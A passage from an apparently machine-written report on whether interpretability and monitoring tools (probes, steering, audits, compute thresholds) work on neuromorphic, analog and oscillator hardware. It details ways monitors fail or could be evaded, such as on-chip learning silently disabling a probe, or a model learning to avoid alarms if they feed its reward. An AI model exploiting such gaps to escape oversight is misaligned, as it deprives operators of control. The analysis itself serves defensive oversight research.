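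A diffusion model's ability to postpone uncertain words until it has more context explains this better than noise averaging out over its many steps. When Feng, Ye and colleagues made a small diffusion model commit to a token eight rounds later, the share of mismatches afterwards fell from 0.835 to 0.265. In their simulation, drawing new weight errors at every step gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same errors throughout, which is evidence against averaging.

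A model can therefore produce good output even when its activations are disturbed. The diffusion model uses the same wrong weights at each step and still produces the right words, but a probe inside it would be exposed to the full error.

These studies all measure task quality or attention, and none tests a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector. Their error sizes allow a rough estimate for steering. Adding $\alpha d$ to the input of an array changes its output by $\alpha(W + \Delta W)d$. If the error $\alpha \Delta W d$ is 15% as large as the intended change $\alpha W d$ and unrelated to its direction, the change in output rotates by about 8.5 degrees in one layer. This is less than the 15 degrees by which 4-bit rounding rotated Varshney's refusal direction. The estimate does not cover how the error grows over dozens of layers.

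### One spiking network on several platforms

Digital neuromorphic chips avoid analog noise, but the same network can still behave differently from one chip to another. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common format for describing spiking networks and reports running the same models on seven simulators and four kinds of chip.

A single leaky neuron produced the same number of spikes on every platform that supported it. Each spike came one time step late on Loihi 2, because that chip checks the threshold before adding the new input. This delay would not affect a count-based probe, but a probe with separate weights for each time step would need those weights shifted by one step.

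Larger networks gave mixed results. The table shows test accuracy on the four chips and on snnTorch, the simulator used to train the recurrent networks. The convolutional network recognized handwritten digits, and the recurrent ones recognized Braille letters from touch. Dashes mark missing results.

| Platform | Convolutional | Recurrent, subtracts threshold after a spike | Recurrent, resets to zero |
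|---|---|---|---|
| snnTorch | 97.9% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Loihi 2 | 98.2% | – | 48.6% |
| SpiNNaker2 | 98.2% | 93.6% | 85.0% |
| Speck | 95.4% | – | – |
| Xylo | – | 85.7% | – |

The researchers also compared activity inside the networks, which is the most direct evidence here about probes. Cosine similarity showed nearly identical spike rates in the convolutional network's first layer on most platforms. Speck and two simulators deviated, though accuracy stayed high. The comparison covered one channel of that layer and averaged over time, so it can't show whether spike timing or deeper layers also matched.

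Pedersen and colleagues attribute the poor agreement of the recurrent networks to their feedback connections, which amplify small differences. Rasch and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary recurrent networks tolerate analog errors especially well. Spikes may explain the contrast, because a tiny difference in potential near the threshold can add or remove a whole spike, and the feedback connections pass that change on.

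The discrepancies had three causes. Platforms implement the neuron equations differently, and chips round the weights. Speck and SpiNNaker2 also process events as they arrive, so their behavior isn't fully deterministic. Operators can measure the first two effects once and allow for them. They would need repeated runs on each chip to measure the third, and the study includes no figures for how much such runs differ.

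### Recalibration

Joshi and colleagues tested recalibration on real devices. They stored the 361,722 weights of an image network in phase-change memory and simulated the rest of the network in software. Accuracy was 93.75% after programming and stayed above 92.6% for a day with a simple rescaling of each layer's outputs. Periodically updating the averages and spreads used to normalize the network's activations kept accuracy at about 93.5%.

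This correction is promising for monitors because it acts on the activations. But it depends on a type of normalization that stores these statistics. Most language models instead compute them for each token, so a monitor for those models would need a separate correction.

An operator could measure the chip's offset by running the same prompts on the chip and on a GPU and comparing the scores. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 prompts would give the offset with a standard error of 0.05. Using different prompts on the two machines would require several times as many, because the variation between prompts would no longer cancel. The operator would need to repeat the measurement as the weights drift, but less and less often. With $\nu = 0.05$, conductance falls by 11% whenever the time since programming grows tenfold, so sensible times would be one hour, ten hours, four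 days and six weeks after programming.

Whether to calibrate or average depends on which error dominates. In Feng, Zhou and colleagues' simulations at 25°C, averaging lowered the mean perplexity of the nine models from 33.9 to 12.8, while a linear calibration lowered it only to 27.8. At 100°C, calibration did slightly better on mathematics problems (65.1% against 61.4% for averaging) and needed less extra energy.

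### Noise-aware training

Developers can also prepare a model for analog hardware by adding random errors to its weights during training, so that it learns to give correct answers despite them. They need to train the model this way only once for all chips. An image network trained this way was 92.8% accurate on Le Gallo and colleagues' chip, compared with 93.7% in software. In Rasch and colleagues' simulations, five of eleven networks stayed within 1% of their original accuracy for at least an hour after programming.

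Such training usually leaves out drift. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* omits it because changes over time are hard to include in the training objective. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* adds drift only when testing the trained model.

The more serious problem for interpretability is that the training rewards correct answers without rewarding activations that resemble the original model's. Yao and colleagues examined images that the original model and their noise-trained models all classified correctly. Under strong noise, the model with standard noise-aware training had an average confidence of 0.90, but only 18% of its ten most-attended image patches matched the original's. A probe or heatmap based on the original model could therefore be wrong about a noise-trained model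 even when that model answers correctly.

Training that also penalizes changes in attention reduced the average change by 86% and raised accuracy under the strongest noise from 58.9% to 70.1%. But the overlap in top patches on those shared images rose only to 36%, so an overseer would still have to refit and retest old tools.

In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional weights to compensate for errors. With these weights, a simulated Llama-3-8B scored between 24 and 32 out of 100 on question answering under noise. When they also reduced the errors caused by unusually large inputs, the score rose to about 44. Training the additional weights is a form of fine-tuning, which tends to harm existing probes more than rounding does. If each chip had its own additional weights, it would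 run a slightly different model, and an overseer would have to validate monitors on each chip.

Researchers could apply noise-aware training to the monitor instead. They would fit a probe to activations from many simulated chips, each with a different $\Delta W$, so that the probe relies on directions that are stable across chips. None of the studies above tried this, though it would need only a GPU.

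### Analysis on a digital copy

If a GPU can reproduce what the chip does, investigators can do the difficult work on the GPU, with noiseless patching and full access to the activations. This is already possible in principle for Loihi 2, whose simulator matches the chip bit for bit, according to Pedersen and colleagues. For SpiNNaker2 and Speck, a simulator may process events in a different order from the chip.

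A copy of an analog chip has to include the chip's own errors. Le Gallo and colleagues' measurement captures these by estimating $W + \Delta W$ for each core. When they simulated an image network with measured weight errors and 8-bit rounding, its accuracy nearly matched the real chip's. A language model with 7 billion parameters would fill about 107,000 such cores. Measuring them all is routine if the operator can read each core's output, but the copy would slowly become outdated as the chip drifts, and faster if the chip learns during use.

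As with non-spiking copies of spiking networks, a software copy can match a chip's accuracy and still answer a particular input differently. When Le Gallo and colleagues had their chip caption photographs, its average scores were almost identical to the software's, but it described some of the photographs differently. An investigator who uses a copy to study a suspicious answer should therefore compare the copy's activations with any the chip has recorded.

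## What an observer can record and change on a running chip

Checking a GPU copy against a chip requires recording what the chip does, and monitoring a model requires doing so for as long as the model is in use. How much an observer can record depends on the chip's circuits and the software that comes with it.

### Access by chip

*Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) reports that software probes on Intel's first Loihi chip could measure spikes, membrane potentials, input currents and weights. Programmers could also inject spikes at exact time steps and modify a network while it ran. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) used similar tools on Loihi 2 to simulate the 302 neurons of a small worm. One probe read the membrane potentials directly, but to record spikes they had to add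 connections from the neurons to extra receiver units and probe those.

Loihi 2 also allows changes during a run. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reversed the sign of the neurons' constant inputs every 4,096 steps. A steering vector could be applied in the same way, because adding $\alpha d$ to a layer's input gives each neuron $i$ a constant extra input $\alpha d_i$. For activation patching, an experimenter could disconnect a layer and inject the spikes it produced in another run. Nobody appears to have tried either method on a language model running on Loihi 2.

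SpiNNaker2 simulates its neurons in software, so a programmer can read or overwrite any potential or weight, but the code that does so uses processing time and memory that the model could otherwise use.

*The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer chip from Heidelberg University, BrainScaleS-2, which has 512 analog neurons. Spikes leave the chip as digital events, and converters can measure many membrane potentials in parallel. The neurons run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones, which makes recording harder. If each neuron fires ten times per second of biological time, the chip emits about 5 million spikes per second of real time.

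On a memristor or flash array with converters, an observer can read the digital output of each multiplication and steer the model by adding a vector to that output before the next multiplication. But some designs pass the analog signal straight to the next stage, leaving no digital value between stages to read or change. The operator can estimate the weights by applying a voltage to one row at a time and measuring the currents, though the estimates are slightly noisy.

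| | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | BrainScaleS-2 | Memristor or flash array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes or outputs | yes, through counters or receivers | yes, through software | yes, as digital events | yes, after conversion |
| Membrane potentials | yes | yes | yes, through converters | none, unless the design adds spiking neurons |
| Weights | exact | exact | exact settings, but uneven circuits | noisy estimates |
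| Injected input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pause | between time steps | with suitable software | no | between multiplications |
| Exact repetition | yes, if any random numbers repeat | not guaranteed | no | no |
| On-chip learning | yes | yes, in software | yes | in some designs |

The differences in pausing come from how each chip keeps time. Abreu and colleagues explain that all cores on Loihi 2 wait for one another at the end of each time step. Slow recording therefore delays the next step without changing its result. On BrainScaleS-2, the capacitors keep leaking even when the observer isn't ready to read them, so a patch has to arrive at the right moment.

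SpiNNaker2 can handle events in a different order from one run to the next, so exact repetition isn't guaranteed. Pausing a run is easier than repeating it exactly. *sPyNNaker* (Rhodes et al., 2018) describes software for the original SpiNNaker that pauses a simulation when the recording memory is full, copies out the data and resumes.

### What recording costs

The most detailed account of recording on Loihi 2 is *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulation of a fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons spread over 12 chips. Each chip has 992 spike counters but held about 11,500 neurons, so each neuron could not have its own counter. The researchers instead gave each core one counter that also stored the ID of the neuron that had fired. If several neurons on a core fired in the same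 step, the counter registered all the spikes but kept only the last neuron's ID.

This lost the identity of fewer than 0.1% of spikes, but the network was extremely quiet, with an average of 0.1 spikes per neuron per second. Each counter served about 96 neurons. If neurons fire independently and a counter receives $\lambda$ spikes per step on average, the share of spikes whose source is lost is

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

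For the quiet network, this gives 0.05%, which fits the measurement. At ten spikes per second, it gives 4.6% with the 0.1-millisecond steps that Wang and colleagues used for this recording, and 36% with 1-millisecond steps. So a method that works on a quiet network could fail badly on a busy one.

Recording also slowed the chips significantly, because the cores have to wait for the embedded processors that run the counters. Wang and colleagues therefore switched the counters off when they measured speed, and the chips simulated one second of brain activity in 12 to 54 milliseconds, depending on the time step. A faster method, which sends spikes out over Ethernet without making the cores wait, was not yet generally available.

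*Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems* likewise turned off all input and output while measuring time and energy. Both choices make sense for measuring computation, but the published figures therefore describe chips running without monitoring. If a company buys neuromorphic hardware to save energy, continuous monitoring might use up part of the saving.

Probes can take up space on a chip as well as time. *A Spiking Central Pattern Generator for the control of a simulated lamprey* (2021) reports that a first-generation Loihi board could hold a network of up to about 30,000 neurons without probes, but only 22,000 with them.

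### Data rates for a billion neurons

Intel's Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons. Suppose each fires ten times a second and the system reports each spike as a 32-bit address, which is 4 bytes:

$$1.15 \times 10^9 \times 10 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 46 \text{ GB per second}$$

Recording every membrane potential as a 16-bit number once a millisecond takes 50 times as much:

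$$1.15 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2.3 \text{ TB per second}$$

A fast data-center link of 400 gigabits per second could barely carry the spikes, and the potentials would need 46 such links. A day of recordings would take up about 4 petabytes for the spikes and 200 for the potentials. These figures also assume that the system runs in real time. The fly simulation ran up to 80 times faster, and the data rate rises in proportion to speed.

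A monitor that needs only spike counts can manage with less. One byte per neuron every 100 milliseconds comes to 11.5 GB per second.

Language models may also have convenient places to record, such as the vector of 1,024 numbers that leaves each of the 24 blocks in Abreu and colleagues' model. At 16 bits per number, these vectors total 49 kilobytes per token. They estimate that the chips would read 6,632 prompt tokens per second and generate 41.5, so recording would produce about 326 MB per second during reading and 2 MB per second during generation. An ordinary computer can handle both rates. The large figures for Hala Point therefore matter mainly for models that have no such small vectors to record, or whose important information stays inside the neurons.

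The observer can also record only some of the neurons, but how well this works depends on how the signal and noise are distributed across neurons. The earlier monitor's average scores for harmless and harmful text were four standard deviations apart. If every neuron carries an equal share of the signal and has independent noise, reading a fraction $p$ of them multiplies this distance by $\sqrt{p}$. Reading a quarter of the neurons reduces the distance to 2 standard deviations, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 95% to about 37%. Reading one neuron in a hundred reduces it to 0.4, and detection falls to about 3%.

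If the neurons share most of their noise, recording a small sample can be almost as informative as recording the whole population. Brain-computer interfaces suggest that this can happen, since they get useful commands from a few hundred electrodes. Researchers could check by recording everything during a slow test run, then use the results to choose which neurons to record in normal use.

### Running the probe on the chip

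A neuron adds up weighted inputs, just as a linear probe does. The operator could therefore add a probe neuron to the chip and connect it to every neuron in a layer, using the probe's weights $w_i$ as connection strengths. If the probe neuron has no leak and starts from zero, its potential after $T$ steps is

$$u[T] = \sum_i w_i N_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of spikes from neuron $i$. This is exactly the score of a count-based probe. If the neuron compares its potential with the alarm threshold at the end of each window and then resets, the chip only has to send out a spike when there is an alarm.

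Abreu and colleagues already use neurons in a similar way. Their model has to rescale each layer's activations by a number that depends on all of them. Because each neuron on Loihi 2 can access only its own state, dedicated neurons collect the whole layer's activations and add up their squares.

Loihi 2 stores weights in 8 bits, which should be enough for a probe. If a probe's 1,024 weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to 8 bits changes its direction by less than half a degree.

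A probe neuron receives only what other neurons send, so it can't read their membrane potentials, or the recurrent state in Abreu and colleagues' model, unless a programmer changes the neurons to transmit them. An on-chip probe also keeps no record of the activations that triggered an alarm. An operator could add a small memory that stores the most recent spikes and sends them out only when the alarm goes off.

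A sparse autoencoder is harder to fit on the chip. One with 32,768 features for a layer of 1,024 neurons needs about 34 million weights for its encoder alone, roughly a tenth the size of the 370-million-parameter model.

### Learning during use

On-chip learning changes weights according to information available at each connection. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) lists what the first Loihi chip provides for this: traces, which are fading records of recent spikes on either side of a connection; two extra variables per connection; and reward spikes that signal success or failure.

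A typical learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one. Suppose each spike from the sender raises a trace to 1, and the trace halves at every step. If the sender fires at step 1 and the receiver at step 3, the trace has fallen to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection's weight rises by 0.025.

Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 support programmable learning rules, and SpiNNaker2 implements such rules in software. Most analog arrays receive their weights from outside, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues built one that can update its own weights (*Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip*, 2023).

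In all these designs the operator can switch learning off by leaving out the learning rule or not running the update. Compression is one practical reason to do so. Wang and colleagues fit the fly's brain onto 12 chips by compressing its connections, and note that the most effective compression mainly suits networks with fixed weights. But switching learning off doesn't work for customers who bought the chip because it adapts.

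Even harmless experience can disable a probe on a chip that learns. Take a layer that computes $h = Wx$ and a rule that strengthens connections between active units. After the layer has seen an ordinary input $x$ of length 1 many times, suppose the total change in its weights is $\eta\,h(x)\,x^\top$. Its response to another input $z$ becomes

$$h'(z) = Wz + \eta\,(x \cdot z)\,h(x)$$

and a probe with weights $w$ gives

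$$w \cdot h'(z) = w \cdot h(z) + \eta\,(x \cdot z)\,\big(w \cdot h(x)\big)$$

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, the ordinary input originally scores −2 and a harmful input scores +1. If $\eta = 1$ and $x \cdot z = 0.8$, the harmful input's score falls to $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, and the monitor misses it. The ordinary input now scores −4, so a lower threshold would still separate the two easily, but the operator would have to know that the monitor needed repair. Learning can also change which neurons represent a concept, and then only refitting the probe would help.

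A cautious operator could let the chip learn for a while, freeze its weights, test the monitor on known examples, and then accept or undo the changes. Undoing them requires a saved copy of the earlier weights. Intel puts Hala Point's capacity at 128 billion connections, so a full copy at one byte each would take 128 GB, a modest amount of storage for something saved only occasionally. The operator should also keep the monitor's alarms out of the reward signal, since the model could otherwise learn to avoid triggering them.

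### Mortal computation

Saving and restoring weights works only if they have the same effect on any machine that loads them. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Geoffrey Hinton, 2022) describes computers for which this is false. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. Hinton suggested that giving up this separation could make computers much cheaper to build and run, because manufacturers could use imprecise analog parts and each machine would learn to make use of its own quirks. In this approach, which he called *mortal computation*, the learned weights would be useless in any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed.

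An overseer could still attach probes to a mortal computer, much as neuroscientists record from a brain, if the hardware had suitable readouts. But the overseer would have no GPU version for computing gradients or patching without noise, and could not test thousands of identical copies in parallel or restore an earlier version on a new machine.

Hinton proposed to pass knowledge between such machines by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another's outputs. The student would have the same weakness for oversight as a non-spiking copy of a spiking network, since matching outputs don't guarantee a matching internal process. Its training data might also lack examples of behavior that the original shows only in rare situations.

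The systems described so far mostly load weights from a file. Abreu and colleagues loaded a published language model this way, though they had checked only one block on one chip against its GPU version. Wang and colleagues started from a public table of the fly's connections. By adding two of the chip's simplifications to an ordinary simulator, they could explain why the chip's average firing rates differed from those in the reference simulation.

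*Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) describes an intermediate case, in which networks were trained with BrainScaleS-2 in the loop so that the weights compensated for differences between its analog neurons. Anyone can copy those weights to a file, but the file doesn't describe the neurons they were adjusted to. Loading the weights onto a second chip and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how mortal such a network is. Self-assembled nanowire networks are closer to Hinton's extreme, because nobody designs their individual connections.

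Mortal computation has a large commercial disadvantage because a company would have to train or distill every machine separately. In his 2023 lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton himself stressed that digital models have an advantage because their many identical copies can share what each has learned. For a company that serves one large model to millions of users, this advantage probably outweighs substantial energy savings. Mortal computation seems likelier to start in small devices that adapt to one user or one robot body.

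### Un-0 and its oscillators

Some proposed hardware has neither spikes nor ordinary activations. In June 2026 the startup Unconventional AI released Un-0, an image generator built from coupled oscillators. An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome, and its phase $\theta_i$ is its current position in the cycle, written as an angle. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) gives the rule by which the phases change:

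$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Each oscillator has its own natural speed $\omega_i$, and the others pull its phase toward theirs or push it away with strengths $K_{ij}$. Training sets the speeds and strengths. To make an image, the model starts from random phases, lets them evolve and passes the result to a decoder, an ordinary neural network.

Un-0's oscillators are still simulated, according to Unconventional AI's own post, and Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* confirms that the simulation runs on traditional computing hardware. Ramesh (2026), in *Naveen Rao’s startup launches oscillator-based AI model Un-0*, says the software is PyTorch. The company had not built a physical chip when it released the model, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built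 on an oscillator architecture*, so the thousandfold energy saving it hopes for is a projection. The trained weights are public, and researchers can read every phase from memory.

A linear probe should read each phase as $\cos\theta_i$ and $\sin\theta_i$ instead of as a raw angle, because angles wrap around. A full circle is about 6.28 radians, so 0.1 and 6.2 radians are almost the same position, but their average, 3.15, is on the opposite side. The rule above also depends only on differences between phases, so turning every oscillator by the same angle leaves the dynamics unchanged. A probe may therefore have to measure phases relative to a reference oscillator.

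A related model suggests that steering could work too. In *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep all the couplings fixed and choose the type of image through one bias $b_i$ per oscillator, which adds $-b_i\sin\theta_i$ to the rule. From the same random starting phases, different biases produced a car, a ship or a truck. These biases resemble a steering vector, except that they come from training and the model depends on them. Un-0 selects the type of image by changing some of the couplings, which Sun and colleagues point out would take more resources on physical hardware.

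In their model, the evolving phases reduce a quantity called energy, and the biases determine which states have low energy. The difference between the energies for two image types, $y$ and $y'$, is

$$E_y - E_{y'} = -\sum_i (b_{y,i} - b_{y',i})\cos\theta_i$$

This is a linear probe on the cosines, with weights taken directly from the model. It measures which of the two types a state fits better, but nobody has tested how well it predicts the finished image.

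An auditor would also have to examine the decoder. Sun and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance from real images (lower is better). Their full oscillator model scored 5.41. The decoder scored 10.14 when retrained without the oscillators, so it can do much of the image generation by itself. Existing tools should apply to the decoder because it is an ordinary network.

Physical oscillators would be harder to observe than simulated ones. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) explains that models of this type describe only phases and leave out the physical details of the device, so a probe developed in simulation would work on a chip only to the extent that the real circuits followed the simplified rule. Speed would also make observation difficult. A related design by Sun and colleagues uses voltages instead of phases, and in circuit simulations its state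 is ready after 10 to 81 nanoseconds. Sampling 4,096 units ten times during the shortest run, at one byte per sample, would produce about 4 TB of data per second. The design reads the state only once, at the end, so observing how it developed would require additional circuits or a simulation.

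## Published assessments of oversight on neuromorphic systems

Besides a readout of a chip's neurons, oversight requires deciding which systems deserve scrutiny, testing them, and making sure that the system in use is still the one that passed the tests. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems undermine all three tasks.

### The case that audits would fail

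Their argument uses a classification of audits from Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. A white-box audit adds access to weights and activations, and an "outside-the-box" audit adds documents about the training data and the development process.

According to Kashif and colleagues, behavioral tests, copies of the weights, and lists of training data are all less reliable for neuromorphic systems because the weights keep changing in response to the system's surroundings. A test describes the system only as it was that day, a copy of the weights goes out of date, and a list of training data can't include what the system learns after it is sold. The researchers add that microscopic differences in weights can change how a whole network behaves, which makes experiments hard to reproduce.

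Most of this is an argument about on-chip learning, which an operator can usually switch off. The picture is quite different for chips with fixed weights:

| Audit | Digital chip, learning off | Analog chip, learning off | Chip that learns during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | as on a GPU | needs repeated tests on several chips | valid until the weights change |
| White-box | exact weights, and activations if the chip exposes them | estimated weights and noisy activations | a snapshot |
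| Documentation | as on a GPU | also needs calibration records | also needs a log of what the chip learned from |

A GPU model that updated its weights during use would cause much the same problems as the chips in the last column. Tests by Pedersen and colleagues give some support to the point about microscopic differences. Recurrent networks amplified small differences between platforms, but the accuracy of their convolutional network changed little.

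In *Beyond Mechanistic Control*, Giordano (2025) similarly warns that verifying a neuromorphic military system once may not predict its behavior after further learning. He recommends starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, where people keep the final authority. He also treats weighing many inputs against a threshold as a special difficulty of neuromorphic AI, which is less convincing because ordinary neural networks do this too.

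Kashif and colleagues also want a new kind of interpretability. In their view, a heatmap for a neuromorphic system would require correlating spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond precision, and the result would be "unintelligible in human time". They propose treating the network as a dynamical system and studying how its activity evolves. An analyst would look for attractors (patterns to which the activity returns after a small disturbance) and neurons that fire in synchrony, and would determine how large a disturbance pushes the network out of a stable pattern.

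Some of the heatmaps that Bitar and colleagues made for small spiking networks were quick to compute and easy to read, so the objection to heatmaps is too strong. Their unreliability is a more serious problem.

Dynamical analysis could help, particularly with recurrent networks. If a model settles into one attractor when it refuses a request and another when it complies, the distance between them would indicate how much noise or steering it takes to turn a refusal into compliance. But the analyst first has to identify which attractor means refusal, for example with a linear probe. The new methods would therefore probably supplement the existing ones.

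### NorthPole and compute thresholds

Regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for its capability. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kashif and colleagues argue that such thresholds could miss neuromorphic systems, which perform little computation when few neurons fire.

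Their main figures come from IBM's NorthPole chip, which keeps a model's weights in memory beside its computing units. IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards and compared them with one Nvidia H100, a GPU common in data centers:

| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 406 |
| Power | 672 W | 700 W |
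| Time per token | 0.99 ms | 2.46 ms |
| Tokens per watt-second | 42.2 | 0.58 |

This makes NorthPole about 73 times as energy-efficient, but the comparison uses the H100's fastest-response setting, which is inefficient for a GPU. A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token when it serves one text, but can use each fetched weight 28 times when it serves 28 texts together. If the H100 kept the same speed per text and drew the same power with 28 texts, it would produce 16.2 tokens per watt-second, and NorthPole's lead would shrink to a factor of 2.6. The real figure for equal batches probably lies between 2.6 and 73.

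More importantly, anyone with the weight file can inspect this model, so the example doesn't show a system escaping an audit. The model is an ordinary transformer with 4-bit weights, which take up 1.5 GB of the cards' combined 3 GB of on-chip memory and stay fixed while it runs. Duan's results suggest that the coarse rounding could disable a sparse autoencoder trained on a full-precision version, but 4-bit weights on a GPU would cause the same problem.

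The EU threshold counts the operations used in training, while the NorthPole figures are for inference, meaning the use of a finished model. The example therefore also doesn't show that a model could fall below the threshold by changing chips. A model that took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train stays above it whichever chip it later runs on. Kashif and colleagues also define FLOPs as operations per second, which is a speed, while the threshold is a total. The 3-billion-parameter model in the example would be far below the threshold on any hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the model would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$.

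The argument is much stronger for a system trained on neuromorphic hardware. Intel's Hala Point has up to 128 billion connections. If each carried ten spikes per second and a regulator counted two operations per spike, the system would need about 124,000 years to reach the threshold. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model this way, counting operations would not detect it. The large spiking language models built so far don't fit this scenario well. SpikingBrain, for example, began as an ordinary transformer and ran on GPUs.

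Some of the laws in the paper are also no longer in force, or never were. Kashif and colleagues' list of binding laws includes the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The list also includes Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed that month when Parliament was prorogued. The paper also cites a January 2025 US export rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind.

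The EU AI Act matters more now than any of these. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to a report in The Next Web that month. The Act presumes that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it as posing such risk. A neuromorphic model below the threshold could therefore come under the stricter rules, but only if someone identified it first.

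### Energy per inference and the weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose two replacements for current metrics but don't test either on a chip. One is *energy per inference*, the energy a chip needs to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They want regulators to require this figure from makers of chips for edge devices, such as cars and medical implants, which process data on the spot. By their figures, Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, while a GPU of similar accuracy uses 10 to 30 millijoules.

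Energy per token measures efficiency well, but it is a poor measure of risk. In the NorthPole comparison, the same language model used 0.024 joules per token on NorthPole cards and 1.7 on H100s processing one text at a time. The model's ability to deceive or help an attacker would be about the same on both. Energy figures could still help a regulator estimate how much AI a site can run. At those rates, one megawatt would support about 42 million tokens per second on NorthPole cards and 580,000 on H100s.

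The *weight-change ratio* is more useful for oversight. Kashif and colleagues report that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection. Counting the flags over a set number of inferences gives

$$R = \frac{\text{number of weights changed}}{\text{total number of weights}}$$

A low and steady ratio would indicate a mostly frozen model, and a sudden rise could mean new learning or tampering. An operator could publish the ratio in a log and restrict any system whose ratio exceeds a limit, without revealing the weights.

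But the ratio $R$ counts changes without measuring their size. In the earlier example of a monitor on a learning chip, learning with a strength of $\eta = 1$ made the monitor miss a harmful input. With $\eta = 0.01$, that input's score would fall only from 1 to 0.984, still far above the alarm threshold of 0. The same weights change in both cases, so $R$ is identical. $R$ can also be low when the damage is severe, if learning changes only 0.1% of the weights but these carry the signal that the monitor reads.

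The measure would also miss analog drift, which changes weights without a learning rule and so raises no flags. The ratio is most informative when it is exactly zero on a digital chip, because that would confirm that learning hadn't altered the weights since the last audit, provided the auditor could trust the flags. Any other value could prompt the auditor to rerun the monitor on known examples, which directly tests whether it still works.

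Kashif and colleagues also suggest building oversight into the hardware, for example by storing audit logs in a protected part of the chip. They want regulators to classify systems by whether their weights are static, change through continuous learning or change through analog effects. This would put NorthPole in a different class from the adaptive systems their argument fits best.

### Nanowire networks

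In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) examine networks that form when someone puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires land at random, so every device is unique. Electrical signals change the conductance where wires cross, which gives the network a short-term memory. Strong signals can break or reconnect whole wires.

When Rager and Webster wrote, nobody had a training method that relied only on these changes. Researchers instead used *reservoir computing*, which leaves the random network as it is and trains a separate readout on its signals. In the simplest case, the readout is a weighted sum of electrode measurements, so it works just like a linear probe. Rager and Webster expected a different approach, physics-aware training, to become important. In this approach, a digital computer uses a model of the device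 to calculate gradients and adjusts control signals until the device produces the right outputs. The device can then run without the computer.

Rager and Webster argue for new safety research partly because self-assembled networks might be cheaper to make than ordinary chips, since they might not need clean rooms and precise lithography. If hobbyists could one day make them from kits, governments would find it harder to monitor who was building advanced AI. Rager and Webster also expect commercial pressure to favor capability over safety. As evidence that safety is neglected, they cite a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing with one paragraph on misaligned AI.

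They also wrote that they knew of no interpretability research on spike-based computing, which overstated the gap, since Kim and Panda had published Spike Activation Maps in 2021. Rager and Webster made a similar remark about the hardware level in a forum version of the article. Experiments since then provide almost no evidence about nanowires.

They consider the objection that researchers could simulate such a device on ordinary hardware and study the simulation. They reply that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. Speed may be the smaller obstacle, because an investigator can run a simulation slowly. Finding out what to simulate is harder. Rager and Webster put one network at 160 million nodes, and they list the small number of working input and output ports among the field's unsolved problems.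 Even 1,000 electrodes would provide only one for every 160,000 nodes. Physics-aware training would help somewhat, because it leaves investigators with a digital model of the device, though a model good enough for training might still miss rare behavior.

*Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* raises a conditional concern. Current nanowire networks mostly have short-term memory, which the paper suggests makes long-term self-improvement less likely. In his own summary of the paper, Rager concludes that advanced AI is "less likely to emerge from nanowire devices" than from conventional designs, because investment goes to standard hardware and nanowires are still hard to manufacture. He expects neuromorphic devices to do better in specialized edge products, where low energy use matters most.

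### The ethics of analog AI

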